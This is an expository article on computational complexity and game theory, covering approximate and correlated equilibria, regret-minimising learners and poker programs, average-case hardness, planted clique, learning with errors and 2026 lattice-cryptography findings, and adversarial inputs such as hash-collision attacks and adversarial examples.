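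An argument called birthday repetition turns the conjecture into a bound for two-player games. Suppose the large game has m players with two actions each. In the small game, each of the two players names a group of about √m of the m players and chooses actions for all of them. Two random groups of this size are likely to contain a pair who interact, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday, so the two players can check each other's choices. Each has about N = 2^(√m) actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the large game takes 2^m steps to solve, the small one takes 2^((log N)²), which equals N^(log N).

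*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) uses groups of unequal size to show that the 1/ε² in the sampling algorithm's exponent is also nearly unavoidable as ε shrinks. Halving the error thus roughly quadruples the exponent. The theorem assumed the PCP conjecture for PPAD and the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, but only the second is still an assumption.

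The limits are worse with more players. Deng and colleagues proved, under the same hypothesis, that for every error below 1 there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error. The best guarantee for three players is 1/2.

It is also hard to find an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem could be used to solve 3-SAT in about 2^(√n) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The 2026 algorithms are far slower than that, and the weaker assumption that Brunner and colleagues propose in place of the refuted one still rules out such a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

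### A traffic light for Chicken

In 1974, Robert Aumann proposed a different relaxation, the correlated equilibrium. A trusted device draws a combination of actions at random and shows each player only their own action. No player can gain by choosing a different action if the others follow theirs.

In Chicken, suppose the device chooses "both swerve", "only Row swerves" and "only Column swerves" with probability 1/3 each. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 and swerving gives 6. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so obeying gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and going straight gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey and get 5 on average, which is more than the 4.67 they would get in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

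To find the best such device, let a be the probability that both swerve, b the probability of each outcome in which exactly one does, and c the probability of a crash. The conditions are

- 6a + 2b ≥ 7a (obey when told to swerve)
- 7b ≥ 6b + 2c (obey when told to go straight)
- a + 2b + c = 1, with none of them negative.

All of these are linear, so linear programming can maximise the average payoff 6a + 9b. The answer is a = 1/2, b = 1/4 and c = 0, which gives each driver 5.25.

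In general, the program has a variable p(i, j) for each combination of actions and a constraint for each recommended action i and alternative i′:

the sum over j of p(i, j) × (u(i, j) − u(i′, j)) must be at least 0,

where u is the row player's payoff. The column player has similar constraints. With 100 actions each, there are 10,000 variables and 19,800 of these constraints, which is no problem for a modern solver. A Nash equilibrium must satisfy the same constraints, but its players choose independently, so p(i, j) must also be a product of a row probability and a column probability. That condition isn't linear, and it is what makes Nash equilibria hard to find.

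### Hedge

Players can also reach a kind of equilibrium by learning from repeated play, without a device and without knowing one another's payoffs. A player's external regret is what the best single action would have earned over all rounds minus what the player earned. The average regret is the external regret divided by the number of rounds.

The Hedge algorithm keeps this low whatever the other players do. It gives each of n actions a weight of 1 and repeats two steps:

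1. Choose each action with probability proportional to its weight.
2. After the round, multiply each action's weight by e^(ηr), where r is the payoff it would have earned, between 0 and 1, and η is a fixed learning rate.

The sum of the weights shows why this works. It starts at n and ends at no less than e^(ηB), where B is the best single action's total payoff. In each round it grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8), where g is Hedge's expected payoff in that round. Comparing the two after T rounds shows that the average regret is at most

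ln n / (ηT) + η/8.

The best choice of η makes this bound √(ln n / (2T)). With ten actions, an average regret of 0.01 takes about 11,500 rounds and a learning rate of 0.04, so an action that earns 1 has its weight multiplied by about 1.04. A million actions would take only six times as many rounds, because the bound depends on the logarithm of n. But each round would take longer, since the algorithm updates every weight.

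### From low regret to equilibrium

If every player has average regret of at most ε, then no player could have gained more than ε per round by always playing one fixed action. The observed frequencies of action combinations are therefore, by definition, an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This concept is weaker than correlated equilibrium because players must decide whether to follow the device before they hear its recommendation.

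Some of these equilibria are strange because they tell players to make moves they would rather not make. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the device tells both players to make the same random choice, so that every round is a tie. A player who ignores the device and sticks to one move also breaks even on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to play rock knows that the other will play rock too, and would rather play paper.

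In two-player zero-sum games, learning does lead to Nash equilibria. Let v be the row player's average payoff. If both players have average regret of at most ε, no row strategy earns more than v + ε against the column player's average strategy, and the row player's average strategy earns at least v − ε against any column strategy. The two average strategies therefore form a 2ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. In the example, each player uses each action a third of the time, which is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. The guarantee covers only the averages, and the strategies in individual rounds may keep cycling.

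### Poker

Running Hedge directly on poker would be infeasible because each action would be a complete plan for every situation. Even a game with only 20 decision points and three options at each has 3.5 billion plans. Counterfactual regret minimization, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, instead keeps a separate regret for each option at each decision point. It weights each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent allow play to reach that point. Zinkevich and his colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum of these local regrets, so making each local regret small is enough to make the total small.

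In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant to compute a nearly exact equilibrium of two-player limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Computing their program Cepheus's strategy took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores. A perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand against it, too little for a person to detect in a lifetime of play.

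With more than two players, the method is no longer guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, but it can still work well. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm combined it with search in Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on one 64-core server. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. This is evidence that it played well against those opponents, but it doesn't show that its strategy was near an equilibrium.

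### Swap regret

Learners need low swap regret to reach correlated equilibria. Swap regret compares what a player earned with what they would have earned by applying a fixed rule such as "whenever I played rock, play paper instead". In the rock-paper-scissors example, external regret is zero but average swap regret is 1, the difference between a win and a tie.

For N actions, older algorithms needed about N log N / ε² rounds to bring average swap regret down to ε. Two 2023 papers, *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein) and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues), independently gave algorithms whose number of rounds depends only on log N when ε is fixed. If an ordinary learner reaches external regret ε in M rounds, these algorithms reach swap regret ε + 1/d in M^d rounds, for any positive integer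 d.

The new learner runs d copies of the ordinary one at different speeds and plays the average of their strategies. The slowest copy keeps the same strategy for M^(d−1) rounds at a time, and the fastest changes every round. While a slow copy's strategy stays fixed, swapping its actions can earn at most what the best single action earns over that period, and the next faster copy earns nearly that much. What each copy could earn by swapping is therefore nearly matched by what the next one already earns, except for the fastest copy, which has no successor and makes up 1/d of the average.

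The new bound is no improvement at practical sizes. With a million actions, Hedge needs 691 rounds for external regret of 0.1, so with d = 10 the new method needs 691¹⁰ rounds, or more than 10²⁸, for swap regret of 0.2. The older bound is about 350 million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The new bound is smaller when the number of actions, N, is extremely large, as it is when each action is a complete plan for playing poker. Both groups therefore obtained the first polynomial-time algorithm for approximate correlated equilibria in games with sequential moves and hidden information, for any constant ε.

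They also proved that the number of rounds must grow either roughly in proportion to N or exponentially with a power of 1/ε. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) extends this limit to sequential games. A learner can need exponentially many rounds to make swap regret smaller than some inverse polynomial in the game's size, even with unlimited computing power.

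That leaves open whether a central planner could find accurate correlated equilibria of sequential games efficiently. For a broader class of games, in which players choose points in a polytope, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is as hard as finding Nash equilibria if the device may use only polynomially many combinations. Their accuracy result for these games depended on the PCP conjecture for PPAD, which OpenAI has since proved. The linear program for Chicken is therefore easy because the game is small enough to write out as a table.

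### Equilibria nobody would choose

An agent that settles for an equilibrium it can compute may get a bad one. Suppose two firms each earn 10 if both adopt a new standard, 1 if both keep the old one and nothing if they differ. If both keep the old standard every day, neither has any regret, because switching alone would have earned nothing, so learning from regret gives them no reason to change.

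A planner with the full payoff table can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. But a table for 50 players with two actions each has 2⁵⁰ entries per player, so large games need a shorter description, such as a network of who affects whom. Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed that one correlated equilibrium can still be found efficiently in many such games, but that finding the best one is NP-hard in several classes. Siddharth Barman and Katrina Ligett proved in 2015 that it can be NP-hard to find even a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one.

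In some games, even the worst equilibrium is tolerable. Roughgarden proved that if the delay on each road grows linearly with traffic, the total travel time of drivers with no regret is at most 2.5 times the minimum. Such a guarantee depends on the structure of the game, because low regret alone doesn't provide it.

A player who knows how learners learn may also be able to manipulate them. In two-player games, low swap regret protects against this. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) considers two independent learners facing a third player who exploits them. If efficient learners could always hold the third player to a benchmark based on coarse correlated equilibria, they could be used to find accurate approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games in randomised polynomial time.

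### What a market can find

Economists use equilibria to predict what people will do. The computer scientist Kamal Jain objected, "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." The reasoning is that a market consists of people and firms carrying out ordinary computations, so if they always reached equilibrium quickly, a computer could find it quickly by simulating them.

If PPAD contains problems outside P, PPAD-hardness implies that no efficient process can reach equilibrium in every game. A particular market may still reach one, because its game may be easy or its participants may start near an equilibrium. A market can also handle larger instances than one laptop can, but a million traders working in parallel speed up a computation by at most a factor of about a million.

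Finding an equilibrium is harder for the market than for the laptop in one respect, because each market participant knows only their own payoffs. Peng and Rubinstein cite a theorem that two players with n actions each must exchange nearly n² bits in the worst case to find an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium for some constant ε. With a million actions each, that is around a trillion bits. The theorem doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD, and it holds even if the players have unlimited computing power. For any constant ε, the players can find an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium by exchanging only a fixed power of log n bits.

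Even approximate market equilibria can be hard to compute. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which buyers with fixed budgets divide up a supply of goods. It shows that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even if each buyer accepts a bundle that is slightly worse, by some constant fraction, than the best they can afford. The proof originally relied on the PCP conjecture for PPAD, but the hardness result now holds without that assumption. The result covers a class of utility functions with diminishing returns, and real buyers may have simpler preferences.

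In *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) ask whether learning must fail to reach Nash equilibria for geometric or computational reasons. They prove that in every nondegenerate game, meaning one without exact coincidences among its payoffs, some learning process converges to Nash equilibria. They conjecture that no such process can be carried out efficiently unless P = PPAD, and prove this for three families of processes.

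Coarse correlated equilibrium is a more believable prediction than Nash equilibrium because simple learners reach it, but it is also less precise. In a coarse correlated equilibrium of Chicken, the drivers can crash in 0% to 20% of rounds, while in the mixed Nash equilibrium they crash in 11%. Coarse correlated equilibrium coincides with correlated equilibrium in this game because each driver has only two actions.

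## Distributions on which the average case is hard

Weaker solution concepts make some games manageable, and typical instances of many other problems are easy. For some distributions, though, almost every instance seems to be hard, and modern cryptography depends on such distributions.

### What counts as fast on average

A problem could naturally be called easy on average if some algorithm solves it in polynomial expected time, but this definition depends on the type of computer. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on most inputs and 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of them, so its expected time is about n + 1. A slower type of computer might need t² steps for what the first does in t. The rare inputs then take 2²ⁿ steps, and the expected time is more than 2ⁿ. Worst-case polynomial time does not have this defect, because the square of a polynomial is a polynomial.

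In 1986 Leonid Levin proposed a definition that avoids the problem. An algorithm with running time t(x) is polynomial on average if, for some ε > 0,

the expected value of t(x)^ε is at most a constant times n.

Squaring the running time now only halves ε. In the example, ε = 1/2 gives an expected value of about n + 1 on the slower computer. Under the definition, the share of inputs that take more than T steps is at most a constant times n/T^ε. If ε = 1/2, an agent that waits four times as long halves this bound on the share of inputs it leaves unsolved.

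### Simple instances can be the worst ones

Whether a problem is hard on average depends on the distribution of its inputs. One candidate, the universal distribution, gives more probability to inputs with short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The universal distribution gives x the probability 2^(−K(x)), and these probabilities add up to at most 1. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls it "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". For any computable distribution, the universal distribution gives every string at least a constant fraction of the probability that the computable one does, so an agent with this prior never rules out a computable environment.

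One might hope that simple instances are also easy. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved otherwise in 1992:

For every algorithm that always halts, the average running time on inputs of length n under the universal distribution equals the worst-case running time up to a constant factor.

The proof has four steps:

1. Let T(n) be the worst-case time of an algorithm A. A short program can run A on all 2ⁿ inputs of length n and print the first one that takes T(n) steps. Call this input x.
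2. The program contains only A, a few fixed instructions and a description of n. So K(x) is at most K(n) + c, where c depends on A but not on n, and x has probability at least 2^(−K(n)−c).
3. All inputs of length n together have probability at most C × 2^(−K(n)) for some constant C. Otherwise, drawing a string and reporting its length would give some lengths far more probability than the universal distribution does, which its dominance forbids.
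4. Among inputs of length n, x therefore has probability at least 1/(C × 2^c). The average time is at least this fraction of T(n), and it cannot be more than T(n).

*Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan, extends the result to algorithms that sometimes err. If a polynomial-time algorithm for a decidable problem errs with probability at most 1/n³ under such a distribution, the problem is in P. If the algorithm erred on any input of length n, the first such input would have a description of about log n + 2 log log n bits, so its probability would be roughly 1/(n(log n)²), which is more than 1/n³ for large n. The algorithm therefore errs on only finitely many inputs, and a table can correct them.

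A preference for simplicity therefore does not make problems easy in general, because "the 1,000-bit input on which this solver is slowest" is itself a simple description. But the theorem is weak at practical sizes. If A is a one-kilobyte program, the constant factor could be around 2^8000, and the average could be tiny compared with the worst case on every input an agent will meet. The universal distribution is also uncomputable, because no program can calculate K(x) for every x, so programs can only approximate the probabilities from below. The short program in the proof would need to run A on 2^1000 inputs to print its 1,000-bit example.

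Complexity theorists therefore usually consider samplable distributions, which are those that some polynomial-time algorithm can generate. Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow found out what easiness on all of them implies for the worst case. As *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) explains, they proved, under an assumption about removing randomness from algorithms, that a problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution exactly when some algorithm solves every input x of length n in time

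2^(O(K′(x) − K(x) + log n)).

Here K′(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x in polynomial time. A later version uses randomised programs and needs no assumption. The bound is large only for inputs whose shortest descriptions take a very long time to expand, such as the slowest input in Li and Vitányi's proof.

### Five worlds

Nobody knows whether NP problems are easy on all samplable distributions. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all still consistent with what mathematicians have proved. They differ in whether NP problems are hard on average and in what people can do with that hardness. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on average.

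| World | What is true | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as useful | Find any solution that it could check quickly |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but they are rare under every samplable distribution | Solve almost every NP instance that an efficient process generates |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Fail on many typical instances, and be unable to use their hardness to keep secrets |
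| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Sign messages, and encrypt them for anyone who shares a secret key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Also send secrets to strangers over a public channel |

Impagliazzo imagined the young Carl Friedrich Gauss's schoolteacher trying to set a problem that Gauss could not solve. In Heuristica such problems exist, but finding one takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss. In Pessiland the teacher can easily draw a hard problem at random, but he can't solve it either. In Minicrypt he can draw a random x, give Gauss f(x) for a one-way function f, and ask for an input that produces this value, already knowing that x is one answer.

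Cryptography needs this ability to generate hard instances together with their answers, and NP-hardness does not provide it. *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out that a code's user benefits from the code breaker's worst case and needs almost every key to be hard to find. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman hoped that the theory of NP-completeness would lead to one-way functions. But the best-known candidates, such as multiplying large primes, came from problems that nobody has shown to be NP-hard.

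One-way functions, if they exist, also limit what an agent can achieve by favoring simple processes that run quickly. A computer can then quickly expand a short key into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. The key is a short description of the string, but an agent that sees only the string cannot efficiently recover it.

### From the worst case to the average case

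Excluding Heuristica requires proving that if NP is easy on average, it is also easy in the worst case. An obvious approach is a reduction that solves any instance by running an average-case algorithm on random ones. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews why this approach has failed. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved in 2003 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if an NP-complete problem had such a reduction with all the random instances chosen in advance.

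Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved the weaker result that, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time, every efficient algorithm errs often on some samplable distribution. The distribution may depend on the algorithm, just as the bad instance may in a worst-case theorem, so an agent could not conclude from this result that a single distribution is hard for all efficient algorithms.

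In 2021, Shuichi Hirahara made the first major advance in many years by proving that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average for samplable distributions, then every problem in the hierarchy has a worst-case algorithm that takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, where n is the input length in bits. This adds nothing for 3-SAT, because writing down a formula with v variables takes at least about v log v bits, so trying all 2^v assignments already meets the bound. The theorem is informative for problems in the hierarchy where brute force takes closer to 2ⁿ steps.

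Every known proof of Hirahara's theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit, although Kolmogorov complexity is not part of the theorem's statement. Goldberg and colleagues explained why by studying the task of distinguishing strings that some program of length s prints within t steps from strings that no program of about that length prints even with more time. (The programs may look up answers to problems in the hierarchy.) If "more time" means a power of t, an efficient algorithm for this task exists exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average. If it means t plus a polynomial in the length of the string, one exists exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Excluding Heuristica for the hierarchy therefore amounts to showing that an algorithm for the first, easier version of the task yields one for the second. Goldberg and colleagues also proved that no argument can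 show this if it would still work when all computers had access to an arbitrary extra source of answers.

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when time-limited Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute on average. This hardness therefore also distinguishes Minicrypt, which has one-way functions, from Pessiland, which doesn't.

### Planted clique

Theorists also study specific distributions that seem hard. One example is the planted clique problem. Among a million people, a coin toss for each pair decides whether they are friends. Then k people are picked at random and all made friends with one another. The problem is to find this group, or at least to tell whether one was planted.

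In a purely random network of n people, the largest group of mutual friends has about 2 log₂ n members, or about 40 for a million people. An agent could therefore in principle find a planted group of 100 mutual friends by checking every group of 41, but there are more than 10¹⁹⁶ of those. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reports that no known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds unless the size of the planted group is at least a constant times √n, which is 1,000 here.

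A calculation shows where √n comes from. Each pair of people gets the value +1 if they are friends and −1 if not. We can add these values over all pairs, or multiply the three values within each group of three people and add the products. In a random network, both sums differ from zero only by chance, and a planted group raises both. The table gives these increases, measured in standard deviations, for a network of a million people.

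| Size of planted group | Sum over pairs | Sum over groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71 | 408 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |

In general, a pattern of v people gives a signal that grows like (k/√n)^v. Larger patterns strengthen the signal when k is well above √n and weaken it when k is well below. Kunisky and Mao combine the counts of many patterns with small treewidth. One of their new algorithms finds groups of more than 0.332√n people in about the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n matrices.

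For smaller groups, an algorithm can guess two members and keep only the people who are friends with both. A correct guess leaves about a quarter of the network but almost all of the planted group, so k/√n doubles. When k is near √n, about one random pair in n is right. Halving the smallest group size an algorithm can find therefore multiplies the running time by roughly n. For 100 people in a million, Kunisky and Mao's best running-time exponent is about 4.2, which means around 10²⁵ steps. No fixed exponent is enough if k grows more slowly than √n.

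The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm finds planted groups of n^(1/2−ε) people for any fixed ε > 0. The evidence is a set of proofs that particular methods fail, including low-degree polynomials, local search and, for a closely related problem, statistical query algorithms. Researchers have also proved lower bounds for sum-of-squares relaxations, a family of increasingly powerful semidefinite programs, though Kunisky and Mao note that these bounds do not quite cover all group sizes below √n.

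The strength of this evidence depends on how well the methods represent efficient algorithms in general. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (2026) calls the failure of low-degree polynomials strong evidence of hardness because, for many problems of this kind, polynomials of degree about log n do as well as the best known efficient algorithms. But Gaussian elimination solves some problems that are hard for both low-degree polynomials and statistical query algorithms. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) also cites a refutation of one formal version of the low-degree conjecture. So there is good evidence that current techniques will not find small planted groups, but weaker evidence that new techniques will also fail.

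### Learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, has a stronger guarantee. The task is to find a secret list of n numbers from equations modulo q whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Suppose the secret is s = 5 and t = 20, and q is 97. Two samples might be

- 14s + 62t ≈ 50 (the exact value is 49)
- 33s + 8t ≈ 33 (the exact value is 34).

Without errors, Gaussian elimination would quickly find the secret. In this example, multiplying the first equation by 33 and the second by 14, then subtracting, eliminates s but combines the errors of +1 and −1 into an error of 33 + 14 = 47. Errors modulo 97 are at most 48 in absolute value, so the combined equation is almost worthless. With hundreds of unknowns, elimination destroys the information long before it finishes.

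No secret is much harder to find than the others. An agent can choose any list u, evaluate the left-hand side of each equation at u, and add the result to the right-hand side. This gives valid samples for the secret plus u. If an algorithm works for 1% of secrets, the agent can try random lists until the algorithm succeeds, which takes about 100 attempts, and then subtract u from the answer. The agent can recognise a correct answer because it leaves only small errors in the equations.

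Regev's theorem goes much further and covers every instance of a different problem, which concerns lattices. A lattice is the set of all points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of n given vectors. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE samples would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest non-zero vector in every lattice, up to a factor polynomial in n. The reduction adds random noise to the given lattice until the resulting equations look like ordinary LWE samples, whatever the lattice. The theorem does not rule out Heuristica, because researchers do not expect computing such rough estimates to be NP-hard.

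LWE also supports public-key encryption, so if LWE is hard, we live in Cryptomania. The receiver publishes many samples and keeps the secret private. To send one bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the samples, and also adds q/2 to the right-hand side if the bit is 1. The receiver uses the secret to calculate the left-hand side, subtracts it from the right-hand side, and checks whether the result is close to 0 or to q/2.

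In April 2024, Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. Reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw (*Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, Communications of the ACM, 2024). In August 2026, Daniel Simon claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for a related problem. PostQuantum (2026) reports that three other researchers responded with a theorem against his approach, and that he posted a revised version in October.

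### Cryptographic assumptions in December 2026

Plain LWE needs large keys, so the US agency NIST's lattice-based standards for resisting quantum computers use structured lattices. In these, shifting one list of numbers and changing some signs produces many equations. The structure saves space and time, but the hardness of problems on unstructured lattices no longer guarantees security.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, assessed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For lattices with a fixed number of structured blocks, the attack takes n^(O(log n)) steps, where n is the size of each block, while the best previously known attacks took exponential time. But the NIST standards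 ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256 and add blocks to increase security, which raises the exponent of the new attack. The new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even their smallest versions, so older attacks remain much faster.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises users of the standards to do nothing for now. CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will matter at sizes used in practice. It also mentions slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, which came from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

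Confidence in unstructured lattices has grown. Anthropic reported no better attack on them, quantum or otherwise. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) notes that three of Anthropic's other papers strengthened the case for this slower alternative.

Some older cryptography is in a worse position. On December 2, the US National Security Agency called for an immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards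 and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods.

These findings do not show that the world is Pessiland, because a weakness in one function does not rule out other candidate one-way functions. Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any function is. But people believe a specific problem is hard on average largely because attempts to solve it have failed, and AI systems are now making many more attempts.

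### Doing well without deciding

An agent that cannot solve an instance may still be able to give a good probability for the answer. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, turns this idea, later developed further with Alexander Appel, into a definition of doing well on average. The agent has to estimate a quantity f(x), such as 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", for inputs from a given distribution. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time estimator Q,

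the expected value of (P(x) − f(x))² is at most that of (Q(x) − f(x))² plus an error that vanishes as the inputs grow.

Suppose someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, plants a group of 100 in the network of a million people. An agent with unlimited time could tell from the network, almost with certainty, how the coin landed. An agent that always gives 1/2 as the probability of heads has an expected squared error of 0.25. Counting friendships typically changes the best estimate by only about 0.002 and hardly lowers the error. If no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better for small planted groups, always answering 1/2 is optimal in Kosoy's sense.

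Such estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. For example, no efficient test can select a sizeable share of all inputs on which an optimal estimator is consistently too high, since lowering the estimates slightly on those inputs would reduce its error. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in some settings, but proving that a particular estimator is optimal can require proving average-case hardness. For the coin toss, it would require proving a version of the planted clique conjecture.

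## Opponents who choose the instance

Instances of the planted clique problem are drawn at random. An opponent can instead choose an instance after studying the agent's algorithm, and then it hardly matters how rare the bad instances are. If a program fails on one input in a billion, an opponent who has found one such input can send it every time. Roughgarden's "Murphy's Law" model of data fits this situation well, because the agent fixes its algorithm first and the opponent then searches for inputs that make it fail.

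### Turning a solver against itself

If SAT is hard in the worst case, an efficient opponent can always find formulas that defeat a given efficient solver. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, use the solver itself for the search. Suppose a solver S outputs a satisfying assignment when it finds one and otherwise reports that none exists. The opponent writes a formula φ that is satisfiable exactly when S misses some satisfiable formula of length n. This is possible because S takes only polynomially many steps, so a formula of polynomial size can describe its run. If S does miss such a formula, φ is satisfiable, and the opponent runs S on φ:

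- If S finds no assignment, it has failed on φ.
- If S finds one, the assignment spells out a formula of length n on which S fails.

For solvers that only answer "yes" or "no", a similar argument gives at most three formulas, at least one of which the solver gets wrong. Vereshchagin, in *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, showed that an opponent can make any efficient randomised solver err with probability close to 1/3. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009), in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*, gave a method that also produces a satisfying assignment for the formula the solver rejects, so the opponent can prove the solver wrong. None of these results requires one-way functions to exist.

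The method is impractical at realistic sizes. If the solver S takes a trillion steps on formulas of length n, the formula φ needs at least on the order of a trillion variables to describe the run. A real opponent would instead use formulas that the solver is known to handle badly, such as pigeonhole formulas against a CDCL solver.

### Keys that collide

Opponents can also exploit easy problems. A hash table stores items in numbered buckets, and a hash function computes the bucket number from the item. Before adding an item, the program typically compares it with everything already in its bucket to avoid duplicates. If n items spread evenly over about n buckets, each insertion takes about one comparison. If they all land in the same bucket, the insertions take n(n − 1)/2 comparisons in total, which is about four billion for 90,000 items. With b buckets and random items, this happens with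 probability only (1/b)^(n−1).

Crosby and Wallach produced such collisions deliberately in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003). One target was the programming language Perl, whose hash function reads a string one character at a time and updates a 32-bit number that starts at zero. In 30 minutes, an ordinary computer found 46 eight-letter strings that bring this number back to zero. Joining any of these strings together also gives zero, so sequences of three yield 46³ = 97,336 colliding strings. Perl took 6,506 seconds to insert about 90,000 of them. A later version with a different hash function took less than two seconds to insert the same strings, so they were bad instances only for the earlier version.

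They also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for signs of attack. It normally handled about 1,200 connection requests per second, but only 24 when the requests collided. A stream of 16 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem, made it miss up to 71% of the traffic.

The fix is to choose the hash function at random and keep the choice secret. In Larry Carter and Mark Wegman's 1979 construction, the program picks a list of secret random numbers when it starts. To hash a string, it multiplies each character by its secret number, adds up the products and another secret number, and takes the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Any two different strings then collide with a small probability. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, an opponent's 90,000 strings produce about 40,000 colliding pairs on average instead of four billion. This holds even if the opponent knows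 everything except the secret numbers.

In Crosby and Wallach's preliminary tests, Perl with a universal hash function of this general kind ran within 10% of its usual speed. Yet *Efficiently Generating Python Hash Collisions* (2019) recounts that the attack worked again in 2011, against web servers. *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* lists sorting routines and programs that match text patterns as other targets.

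### Slightly altered images

An image classifier can label almost all ordinary photographs correctly and still fail when an opponent changes each pixel too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. In 2018, the best defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, classified fewer than half of the images correctly under attack, while undefended classifiers exceeded 95% on unaltered images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises more recent research, which found that larger models and datasets help but that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. This is partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

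In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) consider four explanations for why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. People recognise altered images well, which counts against the first explanation.

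Their argument against the second resembles a process of elimination. Suppose that one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate classifiers (about 10³⁰¹) is perfectly robust. A candidate that an opponent can fool on more than 10% of inputs passes a test on 7,000 random examples with probability at most 0.9⁷⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³²⁰. So 7,000 examples are almost certainly enough to eliminate every such candidate. But testing the candidates one at a time would take about 10³⁰¹ tests.

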